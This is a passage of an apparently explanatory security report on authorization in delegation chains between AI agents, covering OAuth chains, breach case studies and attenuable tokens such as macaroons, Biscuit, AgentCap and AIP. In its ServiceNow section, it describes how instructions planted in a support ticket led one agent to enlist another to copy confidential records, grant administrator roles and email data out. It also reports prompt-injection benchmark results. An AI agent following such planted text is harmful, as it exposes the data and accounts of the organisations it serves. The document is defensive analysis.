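Several proposals would make the record of a delegation chain more reliable. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes recording every delegation in a form that recipients can verify cryptographically. The paper describes this as "preventing privilege escalation across delegation hops", meaning that no agent can gain more authority than the previous one had.

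A record of delegation can't by itself stop an agent from taking data it shouldn't have. Suppose the hotel agent's token accurately records how it got its authority, but the authorization server has mistakenly given it permission to read Ana's whole calendar. The calendar lets the agent copy everything, because every signature is valid and the scope covers the request. Afterwards, the employer can use the record to find out which agent copied the calendar and how it got the authority. This helps the employer decide whose access to revoke and which company to question, but only after the data has been copied.

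To restrict the hotel agent, a server has to compare the hotel agent's authority with what the travel agent had, and refuse if the hotel agent has more. Liu and colleagues' claim is reasonable for a system in which some server always makes this check. The nested actors in an RFC 8693 token aren't enough for the comparison, because they identify each earlier agent but not the scope it had.

Companies also lack common rules for reading these chains. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan et al., 2026) notes that RFC 8693 doesn't define how different systems should preserve, extend, disclose or validate a chain. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) finds a similar inconsistency between token types, so a chain recorded in one type may not carry over cleanly to another. Both documents are individual drafts.

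A complete record of the delegation chain isn't always desirable. If a calendar token carried the full chain, the calendar's operator would learn which hotel agent the travel company uses, which the company may consider confidential. Prasad and colleagues define six ways to record a chain, including ones that disclose all of it, part of it or only the actor. Other parties can check less of the chain when a company discloses less of it.

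Finally, these records cover only authority that passes from one token to the next. If the travel agent uses its own token to add an event for the hotel agent, the record ends with the travel agent. The record is accurate, but it leaves out the company that wanted the change.

### How one ServiceNow agent could enlist another

Delegation can also go wrong inside one company's software, where every agent is genuine. ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work, and its Now Assist product includes AI agents. AppOmni, a security company, found that an attacker could use a fairly harmless Now Assist agent to enlist a more powerful one (The Hacker News, November 2025).

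ServiceNow's Now Assist agents can call on other agents when they can't finish a task alone. Three default settings made this possible: the standard language model supported the feature, ServiceNow automatically grouped agents published to the same channel into one team, and it made each published agent discoverable to the others. AppOmni reports that customers often didn't realise their agents were on the same team.

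In AppOmni's test, a user with few permissions planted instructions in a support ticket. An administrator later asked a ticket-sorting agent to handle it. That agent called a second agent, which could read and change records, and the second agent copied a confidential ticket into one the attacker could read. In other tests, the agents gave an attacker's account the administrator role and emailed the contents of records to an outside address. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

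The attack worked because, by default, the agents ran with the permissions of the person who started the task. Here that was an administrator, who could open the confidential ticket that the attacker couldn't.

ServiceNow confirmed to AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. This response is defensible because customers control all the settings involved. But customers haven't really chosen a default they don't know about, and AppOmni's findings give ServiceNow a good reason to make agents undiscoverable until an administrator decides otherwise.

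AppOmni, which sells a product for monitoring such agents, recommends that a person review each action by a tool that can change records or send email. It also advises customers to split agents into separate teams, each containing only the agents needed for one job.

A delegation record would have been of limited use against this attack. It could have listed the administrator, the ticket-sorting agent and the agent that changed the records, all acting within their permissions, but not the attacker, who delegated nothing and only wrote text that an agent read. Putting the agents in separate teams would have stopped the copying in AppOmni's test, because the ticket-sorting agent could not have called an agent with access to other records.

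## Reachable systems: how far a compromised agent can get

Splitting ServiceNow's agents into teams limits what an attacker can get through any one of them. To limit the travel agent in the same way, Ana's employer first has to work out what the agent can reach, which may be much more than the employer meant to share.

A callee's reach is everything an attacker who controlled it could affect. Security engineers often call this the blast radius. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) defines it as the resources and effects that one mistake or compromise can reach before someone has to make a new authorization decision. This includes services that will act for the agent as well as the agent's own credentials, so the travel agent's reach covers anything a credential broker will do for it.

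### Three layers of reach

- Current tokens open the systems that the travel agent is using for Ana's trip.
- Stored credentials open further systems. They include refresh tokens, tokens left over from earlier trips, and the travel company's own logins at hotels and airlines.
- Secrets in readable data open systems that nobody meant to connect to the trip at all. They are the passwords and keys in any mail, documents or messages that the travel agent can read.

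The employer can list the current tokens, because its authorization server issued them. It can list only some of the stored credentials, since it has no record of the travel company's other logins. Secrets in readable data are the hardest to list, because people paste passwords into emails without telling anyone.

Agents can also spread secrets through the messages they send each other. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, and in early 2026 the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read its database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database held 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained working keys for OpenAI's services. Anyone who read those messages could have used OpenAI accounts that had no connection to Moltbook.

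### Reach, likelihood and damage

Reach differs from both the likelihood of a compromise and the damage an attacker has done. Wiz reported that Moltbook's database exposed tokens for 1.5 million agents, but it did not report that anyone had stolen them, and Moltbook began closing the exposure within hours. A travel company with excellent security could have much greater reach than a careless one and still be the safer choice.

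*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) proposes a way to find permissions that look reasonable for each agent but are dangerous when several agents work together. A positive result means that somebody should review the configuration, but it doesn't establish that any agent had bad intentions or that an attack took place.

Ana's employer can't easily estimate how likely an intruder is to get into the travel company, but it can estimate part of what the travel agent can reach, and it can reduce that part without the travel company's help.

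### Ana's permission graph

One way to estimate reach is to draw a permission graph, which links an agent to its credentials and each credential to the systems it gives access to. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on trust and authorization in agents, describes earlier work that measures impact by counting every resource an agent can access in such a graph.

Suppose Ana's employer grants the travel agent broad access. The agent gets a token for her whole office account, and it still has a token for the expense system from her January trip. Her mail and documents contain three passwords or keys. With narrow access, the agent can only add events to her calendar, and it kept nothing from January.

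```text
BROAD GRANT
travel agent
|-- token for Ana's office account
|   |-- calendar                        current token
|   |-- contacts                        current token
|   |-- mail                            current token
|   |   `-- supplier's portal           secret in data
|   `-- documents                       current token
|       |-- sales database              secret in data
|       `-- cloud storage               secret in data
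|-- expense system                      stored credential
`-- hotel booking system                stored credential

NARROW GRANT
travel agent
|-- calendar (add events only)          current token
`-- hotel booking system                stored credential
```

| Layer | Systems under the broad grant | Systems under the narrow grant |
|---|---|---|
| Current tokens | 4 | 1 |
| Stored credentials | 2 | 1 |
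| Secrets in readable data | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 2 |

Narrowing the office token puts six systems out of reach, including three not listed in the token. The hotel booking system stays in both graphs because its login belongs to the travel company. The count of zero depends on Ana's assistant keeping passwords out of its messages to the travel agent.

Broad grants like this one are common. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026) gives the example of a calendar scheduler with full administrator access to Google Workspace, Google's suite of mail, file and other office tools. It suggests that developers ask for permissions they might need later, find credentials hard to manage, and underestimate what a compromise would expose.

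A count of reachable systems doesn't show how much access a token gives to each one. Ana's calendar counts as one in both columns, although the broad token can read and delete her events and the narrow one can't. A Slack credential leaked at LeanData, a company whose software connects to its customers' Slack workspaces, gave fairly narrow access. LeanData (2026) told customers that the credential let its holder read the directory of users and channels and send messages under a chosen display name, but not read messages. Somebody with that credential could still mislead staff with a false message.

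*Bounded Agents* (2026) deals with such differences by giving each resource a weight between 0 and 1, and each agent a budget. Its definition of the most that an agent can reach has two conditions:

```text
reach of an agent = resources that its scope opens
                    AND whose weight is at most
                    (the agent's ceiling - budget already used)
```

For example, the employer might give the calendar a weight of 0.2 and the mail a weight of 0.7. If the travel agent has a ceiling of 0.5 and has used 0.1, it has 0.4 left, so it can use the calendar but not the mail, even if its token covers both.

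The paper also proves that no agent in a delegation chain can reach more than the agent before it, provided that scope and remaining budget never grow from one agent to the next. A compromised hotel agent could then do no more with Ana's authority than the travel agent could. But the paper's definition of reach includes only resources that an agent can access through the scope it receives. It leaves out the hotel company's own stored credentials and any passwords in the data the hotel agent reads, so the proof covers only one of the three layers.

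### One travel agent with 500 customers

Ana's employer might count two systems in the narrow graph and reasonably decide that the risk is modest. If 500 organisations make the same decision, the travel agent can reach 500 calendars and the hotel booking system, 501 systems in total. If all 500 make the broad grant instead, and each has as many stray passwords as Ana's employer, the agent can reach 4,001 systems. These figures assume only one traveller per organisation.

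No single customer can see this total or do much to reduce it, but it affects all of them because a large store of tokens attracts thieves, as Drift's did.

In May 2026, an attacker breached a store of this kind built for AI agents. It belonged to Composio, which connects agents to other applications and keeps the tokens they need. According to Composio (2026), the leaked connections were 5,001 to the code-hosting service GitHub, 12 to Gmail, one to Google Calendar and a few to other services. Together they made up about 0.3% of its active connections, which implies a total of well over a million. The attacker probably also had access to a cache of 5,241 keys that customers use to call Composio. One of the leaked GitHub tokens was Composio's own and gave access to its production code.

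The leak also affected customers of Hyperagent, an AI agent service that used Composio for some of its connections. Hyperagent's *Composio Security Incident* (2026) reports that the attack affected GitHub tokens belonging to a small number of these customers, but not Hyperagent's own systems. The customers had chosen Hyperagent, not Composio, much as Ana's employer chose the travel company and not the hotel agent.

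An intruder can collect callers' credentials without getting far inside the callee. In June 2026, an intruder collected customers' Salesforce access and refresh tokens from the software company Klue. According to Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026), investigators found no evidence that the intruder accessed anything except the systems related to Klue's integration service. That was fairly good containment for Klue, but it did little for the customers, because Klue kept their tokens in the integration service. Klue later blocked the type of long-lived GitHub token that the intruder used and moved to credentials that expire quickly.

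A callee can reduce the combined exposure by keeping its customers' grants apart. Composio's *Two questions every security review asks us* describes encrypting stored tokens with a separate key for each project and running each tool call in its own container. This should help if an intruder copies the token store or breaks into one container, but it helps less if the intruder controls the service that decrypts everyone's tokens. After the breach, Composio said it was working on letting customers hold their own encryption keys.

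### The Vercel breach

In April 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, disclosed that an intruder had got into its systems through an AI product made by another company, Context.ai. Context.ai had released the product, AI Office Suite, in June 2025. Its agents could build documents and presentations, and users could let them act in other applications.

Vercel was not a Context.ai customer, but Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) reports that at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. It adds that Vercel's settings appear to have let the employee give this access to the company's Google Workspace.

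The incident seems to have begun in February 2026, when password-stealing malware infected a Context.ai employee's computer, according to the security company Hudson Rock, quoted in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026). In March, Context.ai found an intruder in its Amazon cloud environment. It brought in investigators, told one customer and shut down the environment and the consumer product. It learned only in April, partly from information Vercel supplied, that the intruder had probably also taken users' OAuth tokens.

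Some early accounts give a much longer timeline. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) at first dated the initial compromise to June 2024 and concluded that the intruder had been active for 22 months. On 21 April it corrected the start to February 2026 and the duration to about two months. It also withdrew its suggestion that the breach had exposed customers' secrets across the whole platform.

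Vercel (2026) reports that the intruder used the compromise of Context.ai to reach the employee's Google Workspace account, and from there the employee's Vercel account and a Vercel environment. The intruder then decrypted some customers' environment variables, which are named settings that a program reads when it is built or run. Developers often use them to store database passwords and keys to other services.

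At the time, Vercel customers could mark a variable as sensitive, which prevented anyone from reading its value after it was saved. The intruder decrypted variables that weren't marked this way. Trend Micro concluded that the intruder appears not to have accessed the sensitive ones.

Vercel encrypted variables in storage whether or not they were marked sensitive, but its systems would decrypt the unmarked ones for an account with enough access, and the intruder had one. An earlier Vercel announcement, *Sensitive environment variables are now available*, explains that the system could decrypt sensitive values only during builds. One of Trend Micro's tables describes the unmarked variables as unencrypted in storage and attributes this to Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, but Help Net Security quotes Rauch as saying that Vercel encrypts all customer variables in storage.

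Vercel described the affected customers as a "limited subset" and later found a small number of additional compromised accounts, but its bulletin gives no total. It is also unclear how many of the exposed keys were used. Trend Micro cites one customer who said OpenAI had warned him on 10 April, nine days before the disclosure, about a leaked key he had kept only at Vercel. This single public report doesn't establish how the key leaked.

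Vercel told customers to replace any password or key stored in a variable not marked sensitive, and warned that deleting a project would not make its exposed keys safe. It also improved its activity log and gave teams an overview of their variables. NewReleases' *github vercel/vercel vercel@51.8.0* lists a change that made new production variables sensitive by default in Vercel's command-line tool, although the release notes don't mention the breach.

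Vercel later replaced the optional mark with a required choice between two types, Config and Secret. According to Vercel's *Config and Secret environment variables*, updated in August 2026, authorised members can read a Config value after saving it, but not a Secret. Requiring a choice makes it harder to leave a password readable by oversight. But Vercel also retired a policy that let a team force every new production variable to be sensitive, so a developer who picks the wrong type can still leave a password readable. Vercel closed the incident on 16 October.

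A person made the grant in this case and no agent called another, so there is no evidence here about which permissions an assistant would choose to give a travel agent. The grant also lasted beyond any single job, whereas an assistant could get a token that expires when the trip is booked. The rest applies fairly directly to Ana's employer. An outside company held a broad token so that its agents could act for a user, a thief stole the token from that company, and the user's employer had no control over how the company stored it.

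### Does the callee or the caller determine reach?

After a breach, each side can blame the other. Context.ai lost the token, but Vercel's settings allowed the token to have so much access. How far an attacker gets depends on the caller as well as the callee, so customers of the same compromised callee aren't equally exposed. Okta, which makes login software, used Drift, and thieves stole its tokens in 2025. Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* reports that the thieves tried to use these tokens to get its customer records, but Okta's existing controls stopped them.

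A calling agent can also have more access than anyone chose to give it. Practitioners interviewed for *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) worried about agents that inherit all of their creators' permissions. If a doctor with access to patient records creates such an agent and shares it, a colleague without that access may be able to see the records through the agent. An attacker who compromises the agent gets access to everything its creator could open.

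Even a carefully limited credential can give access to more than its designers intended. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno et al., 2026) describes an attack on the hosting company Railway in October 2026. The intruder obtained a credential that Railway had meant only for completing software builds, but another internal system also accepted it and returned records of other builds, including some customers' variables. Over the whole attack, the intruder decrypted variables from at most 1.85% of workspaces, or about 100,000. A permission graph based on what Railway intended would not have shown that connection, so Ana's employer should test which systems accept a token as well as read its scope.

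The caller's configuration therefore largely determines which systems the current tokens can reach, while the callee largely determines what data it stores. Whether secrets are exposed in readable data depends on both the access granted and how the caller handles secrets. People further along the chain have less control. Vercel's customers had no say over the access the employee granted to Context.ai, and could at most have marked their environment variables as sensitive.

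The security company SpecterOps thinks that discussion of the Vercel breach focused too much on the "Allow All" grant. *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can't Wait* (2026) accepts that a narrower grant would have reduced the reach, but argues that a company with narrow grants still doesn't know which tools its employees have connected or what an attacker could get to from a particular token. SpecterOps sells software for mapping such connections, but its point is sound, because Ana's employer can't narrow a grant it doesn't know about.

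### Is a read-only grant low risk?

A thief whose token can only read Ana's mail may still be able to change the sales database, if the mailbox contains a password that allows this. The token's scope remains read-only, and the mail server's log shows only reads. Developers often treat read-only access as the safe option because the token can't delete messages, send any or spend money, and it is safer than full access to the same mailbox.

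The Vercel intruder, like the Drift thieves, needed only read access to look for such secrets. The variables could contain keys to customers' databases, payment services and cloud accounts. Read-only access is therefore low risk only if the data is harmless to read.

Some read-only grants do meet this condition. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) contrasts full calendar access with permission to read only availability. A travel agent with the availability permission can see when Ana is busy, but not whom she is meeting or a meeting password pasted into an invitation. Permission to read her whole calendar is also read-only, but would reveal both.

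The employer could also search mail and documents for passwords and move them into storage that people can't read back, like Vercel's Secret type for variables. A search will miss some, particularly those written in ordinary sentences. For Ana's trip, it is easier to give the travel agent no access to her mail, so that it can't read any passwords the search missed there.

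## Tokens that can be narrowed but not widened

A narrow grant to the travel agent protects Ana's employer further along the chain only if the travel agent can't pass on more authority than it received. Attenuation means deriving a new grant of authority that permits no more than the original, and usually less. With a suitable token, the travel agent can do this itself by adding a restriction and giving the resulting token to the hotel agent. The system that receives the token can confirm that nobody has removed a restriction.

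### Narrowing a token without asking the issuer

The travel agent could instead ask an authorization server for a narrower token, as in token exchange. The server decides what the hotel agent gets and can refuse the request. But the server has to be online and recognise an agent from a company that may have no relationship with Ana's employer.

An agent can't on its own narrow an ordinary signed token. If the travel agent replaced "$1,200" with "$600", the signature would no longer match, and only the issuer could make a new one.

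*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) compares three ways for an intermediary to give somebody limited access to another company's service. The intermediary can make every request itself, ask the service for a new restricted credential, or derive one from the credential it already has. Deriving one avoids both relaying requests and the delay of contacting the service for a credential.

The drawback is that Ana's employer may not learn of a derived token until somebody uses it, so the employer cannot refuse it beforehand. Any limit on passing the authority further has to be in the token already.

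### How macaroons work

A macaroon is a token that carries a list of restrictions, which Birgisson and colleagues call caveats. It relies on a keyed hash, a calculation that turns a message and a secret key into a short string. Anyone with the key can repeat the calculation, but nobody can feasibly recover the key from the string.

Suppose the employer's payment service issues a macaroon to Ana's assistant. The service chooses an identifier, "grant 417", and hashes it with a root key that only the service knows. The result is the first signature. To add a restriction, the service or any later holder hashes the restriction with the previous signature as the key:

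```text
signature 0 = hash(root key,    "grant 417")
signature 1 = hash(signature 0, "at most $5,000")
signature 2 = hash(signature 1, "at most $1,200")
signature 3 = hash(signature 2, "at most $600")
```

Here the payment service adds the $5,000 limit, the assistant adds the $1,200 limit and the travel agent adds the $600 limit. Each macaroon contains the identifier, all the restrictions added so far and only the latest signature. So the hotel agent receives "grant 417", three restrictions and signature 3.

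When the hotel agent requests a payment, the service starts from its root key, recalculates the whole chain and compares the result with signature 3. If they match, it checks the request against every restriction. A $700 payment satisfies two of the restrictions but breaks the third, so the service refuses it.

To remove the $600 limit or raise it to $900, the hotel agent would need signature 2, which it can't calculate from signature 3. It can use signature 3 as a key to add "at most $3,000", but the $600 limit would still apply. Expiry times work the same way. *Macaroons* (Madden, 2024), a talk on using these tokens with OAuth, gives the effective expiry as the earliest of the original time and any added later.

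The travel agent still has signature 2 after it makes the smaller token, so it can still spend up to $1,200. If it gives signature 2 to the hotel agent, the hotel agent gets the travel agent's limit but no more.

These guarantees depend on the hash and on how the scheme uses it. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) formally defines security for macaroons and analyses several constructions. Birgisson and colleagues report that it includes complete proofs for three constructions and shows that one kind of restriction needs encryption that also detects tampering.

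A third-party caveat is a restriction that requires proof from another service. For example, the assistant could add "only if the employer's travel desk confirms that this hotel is on its list". The restriction contains two encrypted copies of a fresh key, one for the travel desk and one for the payment service. The hotel agent takes the restriction to the travel desk, which checks the hotel and uses the key to make a short-lived proof. The payment service decrypts its own copy of the key to check the proof, so it doesn't need to contact the travel desk directly.

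Macaroons are also fast. On the server Birgisson and colleagues used, computing a keyed hash took 2.8 microseconds, while signing with RSA, a common public-key method, took 458 microseconds.

### Biscuit and public keys

The main weakness of macaroons is that a service needs the root key to check one, and anyone with that key can also create macaroons with any permissions. This is acceptable if the payment service both issues and checks its own macaroons. It becomes dangerous if Ana's employer wants several services to accept the same token, because an attacker who breaks into any of them can steal the key. Clever Cloud's *Biscuit, the foundation for your authorization systems* (2021) gives this risk as one reason for creating Biscuit.

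Biscuit replaces the keyed hashes with digital signatures, which use a private key for signing and a public key for checking. The token is a list of blocks, and each signature covers a block and a fresh public key:

1. The employer writes the first block, creates a fresh pair of keys, and signs the block and the fresh public key with its own private key. It puts the fresh private key in the token and gives the token to the assistant.
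2. The assistant writes a block containing its restrictions and creates another pair. It signs the block and the new public key with the private key that it found in the token.
3. The assistant replaces that private key with the new one and passes the token to the travel agent, which can repeat the process.

A service that knows the employer's public key can check the first block, which gives it the public key for the second, and so on to the last block. The hotel agent can't remove the travel agent's block, because it would need the private key that the travel agent used and then took out of the token. The software guide *Biscuit authentication and authorization token* explains that a holder can add a block offline, but that changing or removing one makes the signature check fail.

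The calendar and the payment service could then accept the same Biscuit without sharing any secret. As with other tokens that have several audiences, though, a dishonest calendar provider could try Ana's token at the payment service. The travel agent can prevent this by attenuating the token, adding "only at the calendar" just before sending it there. Birgisson and colleagues suggest something similar for web cookies, which a browser could limit to one network address and a few seconds before sending them.

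Macaroons and Biscuit are both less established than OAuth. Madden gives the lack of a standard as a reason not to use macaroons. Biscuit has a public specification and is an Eclipse Foundation project. The foundation lists versions in Rust, Java, Haskell, Python and JavaScript, and a progress review in July 2026.

### Ana's grant in numbers

Suppose the assistant receives its grant at 9:00, calls the travel agent at 10:00, and the travel agent calls the hotel agent at 10:10.

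| Holder | Spending limit | Lifetime | Expires | Further delegations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office assistant | $5,000 | 8 hours | 17:00 | 2 |
| Travel agent | $1,200 | 30 minutes | 10:30 | 1 |
| Hotel agent | $600 | 5 minutes | 10:15 | 0 |

If the travel agent waits until 10:28 and then makes a five-minute token, the hotel agent gets only two minutes, because the 10:30 limit still applies.

The other two limits are harder to enforce than they appear in the table. The hotel agent can't add another delegation to the chain, because the payment service would count three delegations and the grant allows only two. But it could give an unchanged copy of its token to another agent, and the service can't detect this with a plain bearer token. A limit on delegations therefore works only if the token is also sender-constrained.

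The spending limit has a similar weakness. If the payment service checks each payment against the limit separately, the hotel agent can pay $600 several times in five minutes. The travel agent could also give three hotel agents $600 each. Every token is narrower than the travel agent's own, but together they permit $1,800. To prevent both, the payment service has to keep a running total for the original grant and another for each branch.

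### AgentCap

Three proposals from 2026 apply attenuation to AI agents, and they differ in who creates the smaller grant and which limits can shrink.

*AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, November 2026) describes a system that puts a checkpoint between an agent and its tools. The model generates a proposed tool call with a stated purpose. A policy engine outside the model checks the proposal against the developer's rules and, if it passes, issues a signed token for that action and resource. A gateway checks the token before the call reaches the tool. In a sample banking policy, the token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and permits one call.

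An agent can delegate part of a token to another agent in the same session if the two grants satisfy five conditions:

```text
new action    = old action
new resource  = old resource
new calls    <= old calls
new expiry   <= old expiry
new depth    <  old depth
```

A token's depth is the number of further delegations it allows. Depth has to fall at every step, so every chain ends. The gateway works back from the last token to the first, checking at each step that the signature is valid, that the token doesn't widen the authority it was given, and that the token hasn't been revoked.

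Because the action and resource must stay the same, the gateway never has to check whether one permission is narrower than another. But an agent with permission to read a calendar can't derive permission to read only Tuesday's entries, and would have to request a different token from the policy engine. The budget also counts calls rather than dollars, so these conditions can't express the fall from $1,200 to $600.

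Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacks from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, another benchmark that plants instructions in tool results. They wrote the policies from descriptions of the tools and tasks and did not change them after seeing results. The table shows the results without and with AgentCap.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
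|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% to 5.1% | 73.6% to 74.9% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% to 0.0% | 75.7% to 75.0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% to 8.6% | 74.1% to 69.9% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% to 0.0% | 73.0% to 69.9% |

Without attacks, AgentCap lowered task completion by 2.0 to 7.2 percentage points. Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences may be due to chance. Some of the attacks that still succeeded aimed only to change the agent's written answer, which a checkpoint on tool calls can't prevent. Others succeeded because the policy left an input unprotected or a data source unlabelled.

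These are good results, but they provide little evidence about attenuation because the benchmarks mostly test the checks on individual tool calls. In a much smaller test of delegation, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to enlarge delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. Checking a three-level chain took a median of 0.15 milliseconds. Suresh and Gao list delegation between separately run organisations, as in Ana's case, as future work.

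### The Agent Identity Protocol

*AIP* (Prakash, March 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol, whose invocation-bound tokens come in two forms. A compact token is an ordinary signed token for a single call, which nobody can narrow after the issuer signs it. A chained token is a Biscuit, which each agent can narrow before passing it on.

The first block of a chained token sets the permitted tools, a spending limit, an expiry time and a maximum number of delegations. Each delegation block names the agents giving and receiving authority, narrows the limits, and gives a reason. Services must reject a block with an empty reason, but they can't tell whether a reason is true. The agent that does the work can add a final block with the cost and a fingerprint of the result.

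AIP's rules are more flexible than AgentCap's because an agent can drop tools from the list and lower a dollar limit. But the token only states this limit. Prakash explains that the service leaves adding up payments to the software that runs the agents.

For A2A calls, the caller puts the token in the task's metadata rather than in a header, so the travel company's software would have to keep the token out of its model's context.

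The security test covered six kinds of attack, such as using a tool outside the grant, presenting an expired token and exceeding the permitted number of delegations. Prakash repeated each attack 100 times, and AIP rejected all 600 attempts, though these repeated the same six checks. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six kinds but allowed extra delegations and empty reasons. AIP's advantage on those two is less impressive because an ordinary token has no rule on either. In a separate test, AIP rejected all 100 attempts to widen a grant.

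AIP added about 0.2 milliseconds to an MCP tool call on a single computer. In ten runs where one agent using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash delegated to another using the same model, it added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to a total of about 2.7 seconds. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes to the token. Speed is not a reason to avoid attenuation, but Prakash has not tested the protocol between companies or with real users.

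### InterSAGE

*INTERSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, August 2026) bases permissions on each agent's identity rather than on a single task. A central registry signs a card for every agent, listing the largest set of permissions it may ever use. Before an agent can create a helper, the trusted software that holds the agent's private key checks that the helper's permissions are a subset of the agent's own. The registry then issues the helper a card, which can't outlast the parent agent's card.

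This is closer to asking a server for a smaller token than to narrowing one offline. The helper also has to belong to the same organisation as its parent, so Ana's assistant couldn't create a card for the travel company's agent. Instead, the two agents would open a session with only the permissions that appear on both cards, and the called agent's policy could remove more. If the assistant's card lists calendar, mail and payments, and the travel agent's lists calendar and hotel booking, the session covers only the calendar.

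Zou and colleagues argue that InterSAGE withstands a failure that AIP doesn't. Someone who takes over AIP's first issuer can create tokens with every permission that issuer controls. In InterSAGE, the company that runs an agent can't give it more permissions than its developer declared. The advantage is plausible, but it depends on an honest registry, and Zou and colleagues have left performance tests and detailed proofs to later papers.

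| | AgentCap | Agent Identity Protocol | InterSAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who narrows the grant | The delegating agent, within the developer's policy | The delegating agent, offline | The agent's trusted software and the registry |
| What can shrink | Calls, lifetime, depth | Tools, spending limit, lifetime, depth | Permissions, lifetime, depth |
| Attempts to widen or reuse authority | 9 of 9 rejected | 100 of 100 rejected | No test |
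| Added delay | 0.15 ms for a three-level chain | About 0.2 ms for a tool call | No measurement |

### Does narrowing keep the whole chain within Ana's grant?

The case for all these designs is that no agent can pass on more authority than it has. If the travel agent's grant permits only what the assistant's does, and the hotel agent's permits only what the travel agent's does, then the hotel agent's permits only what the assistant's does. The same reasoning covers a chain of any length. So if the assistant's grant matches what Ana agreed to, no agent in the chain can use her authority for anything else, even if it is malicious. *Bounded Agents* uses the same form of argument to prove that reach can't grow along a chain.

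The logic is sound, but it needs four premises:

- The first grant is correct.
- Every resource server checks the restrictions.
- The permissions at different steps are comparable.
- Nobody combines separate grants.

These tokens require a correct first grant, but Ana's assistant starts with a $5,000 limit for a trip that should cost at most $1,200. The rules prevent an agent from passing on more than it has, but they don't require it to pass on less. An assistant misled by planted text could give the travel agent the full $5,000, and every later check would succeed. As with transaction tokens, the employer can avoid this by taking the limit from Ana's request.

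AgentCap includes a tool that checks the developer's policy for mistakes before anyone uses the policy. In a customer service policy, the tool found two conflicting rules that prevented any agent from ever obtaining permission to delete a customer. It can also flag dangerous pairs of permissions, but Suresh and Gao acknowledge that it can't make up for a policy that permits too much.

A restriction also has no effect at a server that ignores it. A macaroon service is supposed to refuse a request unless it can confirm every restriction, including any it doesn't recognise. If a service skips the unfamiliar ones, the hotel agent may get much more access than the travel agent intended. AIP can't prevent this either, since it assumes that servers do their checks. That is a lot to assume, given that a 2025 scan by the security company Knostic, cited by Prakash, found no authentication on any of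 about 2,000 MCP servers.

Most permissions are hard to compare unless they are numbers in the same unit. Transaction tokens have this problem even inside one company, and it is worse between companies, because the hotel's permission to "reserve" a room might include charging a fee if Ana doesn't arrive, which her employer never meant to allow. Subramanian and Sengupta (2026), in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, rely on each service to check that permissions only narrow along a chain, but note that how to decide this is "domain-specific".

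AgentCap avoids this difficulty by keeping the action and resource the same, and InterSAGE uses a fixed list of permissions. A macaroon service tests the request against each restriction instead of comparing restrictions with each other. This is the most elegant approach, although the service still has to interpret every restriction. None of these designs can translate between two companies that use the same word for different things.

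The argument also covers only one chain at a time, but an agent may hold several grants. The travel agent might have permission to read Ana's calendar from one task and permission to send messages for her from another. Each grant is within its limits, but together they let the agent send her calendar to a stranger. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that delegations can branch and merge, and lists limits on combined authority among the main unsolved problems.

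AgentCap lets developers forbid particular combinations of permissions within a session. Its banking policy has 11 permissions and forbids 9 of the 55 possible pairs. Such a rule can't easily cover Ana's case, because the travel company may hold grants from many customers and no single policy engine has a record of them all.

### Misuse within the limits

Even if all four premises hold, an agent can misuse the permissions it has. The hotel agent could spend its $600 on a $200 room at a hotel the attacker owns. The payment is within the limit, the token hasn't expired and every signature is valid. Neither Prakash's protocol nor the one by Zou and colleagues is meant to prevent this kind of misuse.

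Tighter limits on time and number of calls offer only partial protection. In one of Suresh and Gao's tests, a simpler system with only those limits allowed eight calls before its budget ran out, because it couldn't distinguish an attacker's call from a legitimate one.

More specific restrictions leave less room for misuse. The travel agent could limit the hotel agent's token to one hotel, three nights and an exact price, but it knows these details only after a room search. Subramanian and Sengupta deal with this by issuing tokens in two stages. In their example, a user gives a coordinating agent $5,000 for a holiday, and the coordinator gives a flight agent a limit of $1,500. At first the flight agent can only hold seats. Once the user accepts the plan, the coordinator replaces the flight agent's token with one that lets it pay a more exact amount.

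AgentCap also checks where important inputs came from, and refuses a payment if the recipient appears only in untrusted text. This would stop a payment to a planted account number, but it could also block a genuine deposit, because Ana's assistant would normally get the hotel's account number from the travel agent's reply. The employer would have to supply the number from a source it trusts, such as its own list of suppliers, or trust the one in the travel agent's reply.

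## Identity checks, task limits, approval and revocation

Even if a token limits the travel agent to one hotel and $600, Ana's employer still has to decide whether to deal with this agent at all, which job the token is for, when a payment needs Ana's approval, and how to revoke the permission.

### How A2A signs an Agent Card

AG2's developer guide *Card Signing* explains that someone who alters or replaces the travel agent's card could redirect the assistant's calls, remove a login requirement or advertise abilities the agent lacks.

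Ghumare describes how version 1.0 of A2A lets the assistant detect such changes:

1. The travel company converts its card to a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order and no optional spacing, so that any program with the same card produces exactly the same text.
2. The company signs that text with its private key and attaches the signature to the card. A header identifies the key and can give a web address for the matching public key.
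3. The assistant fetches the card, converts it to the same standard form and checks the signature with the public key. If anybody has changed the contents since the company signed them, the check fails.

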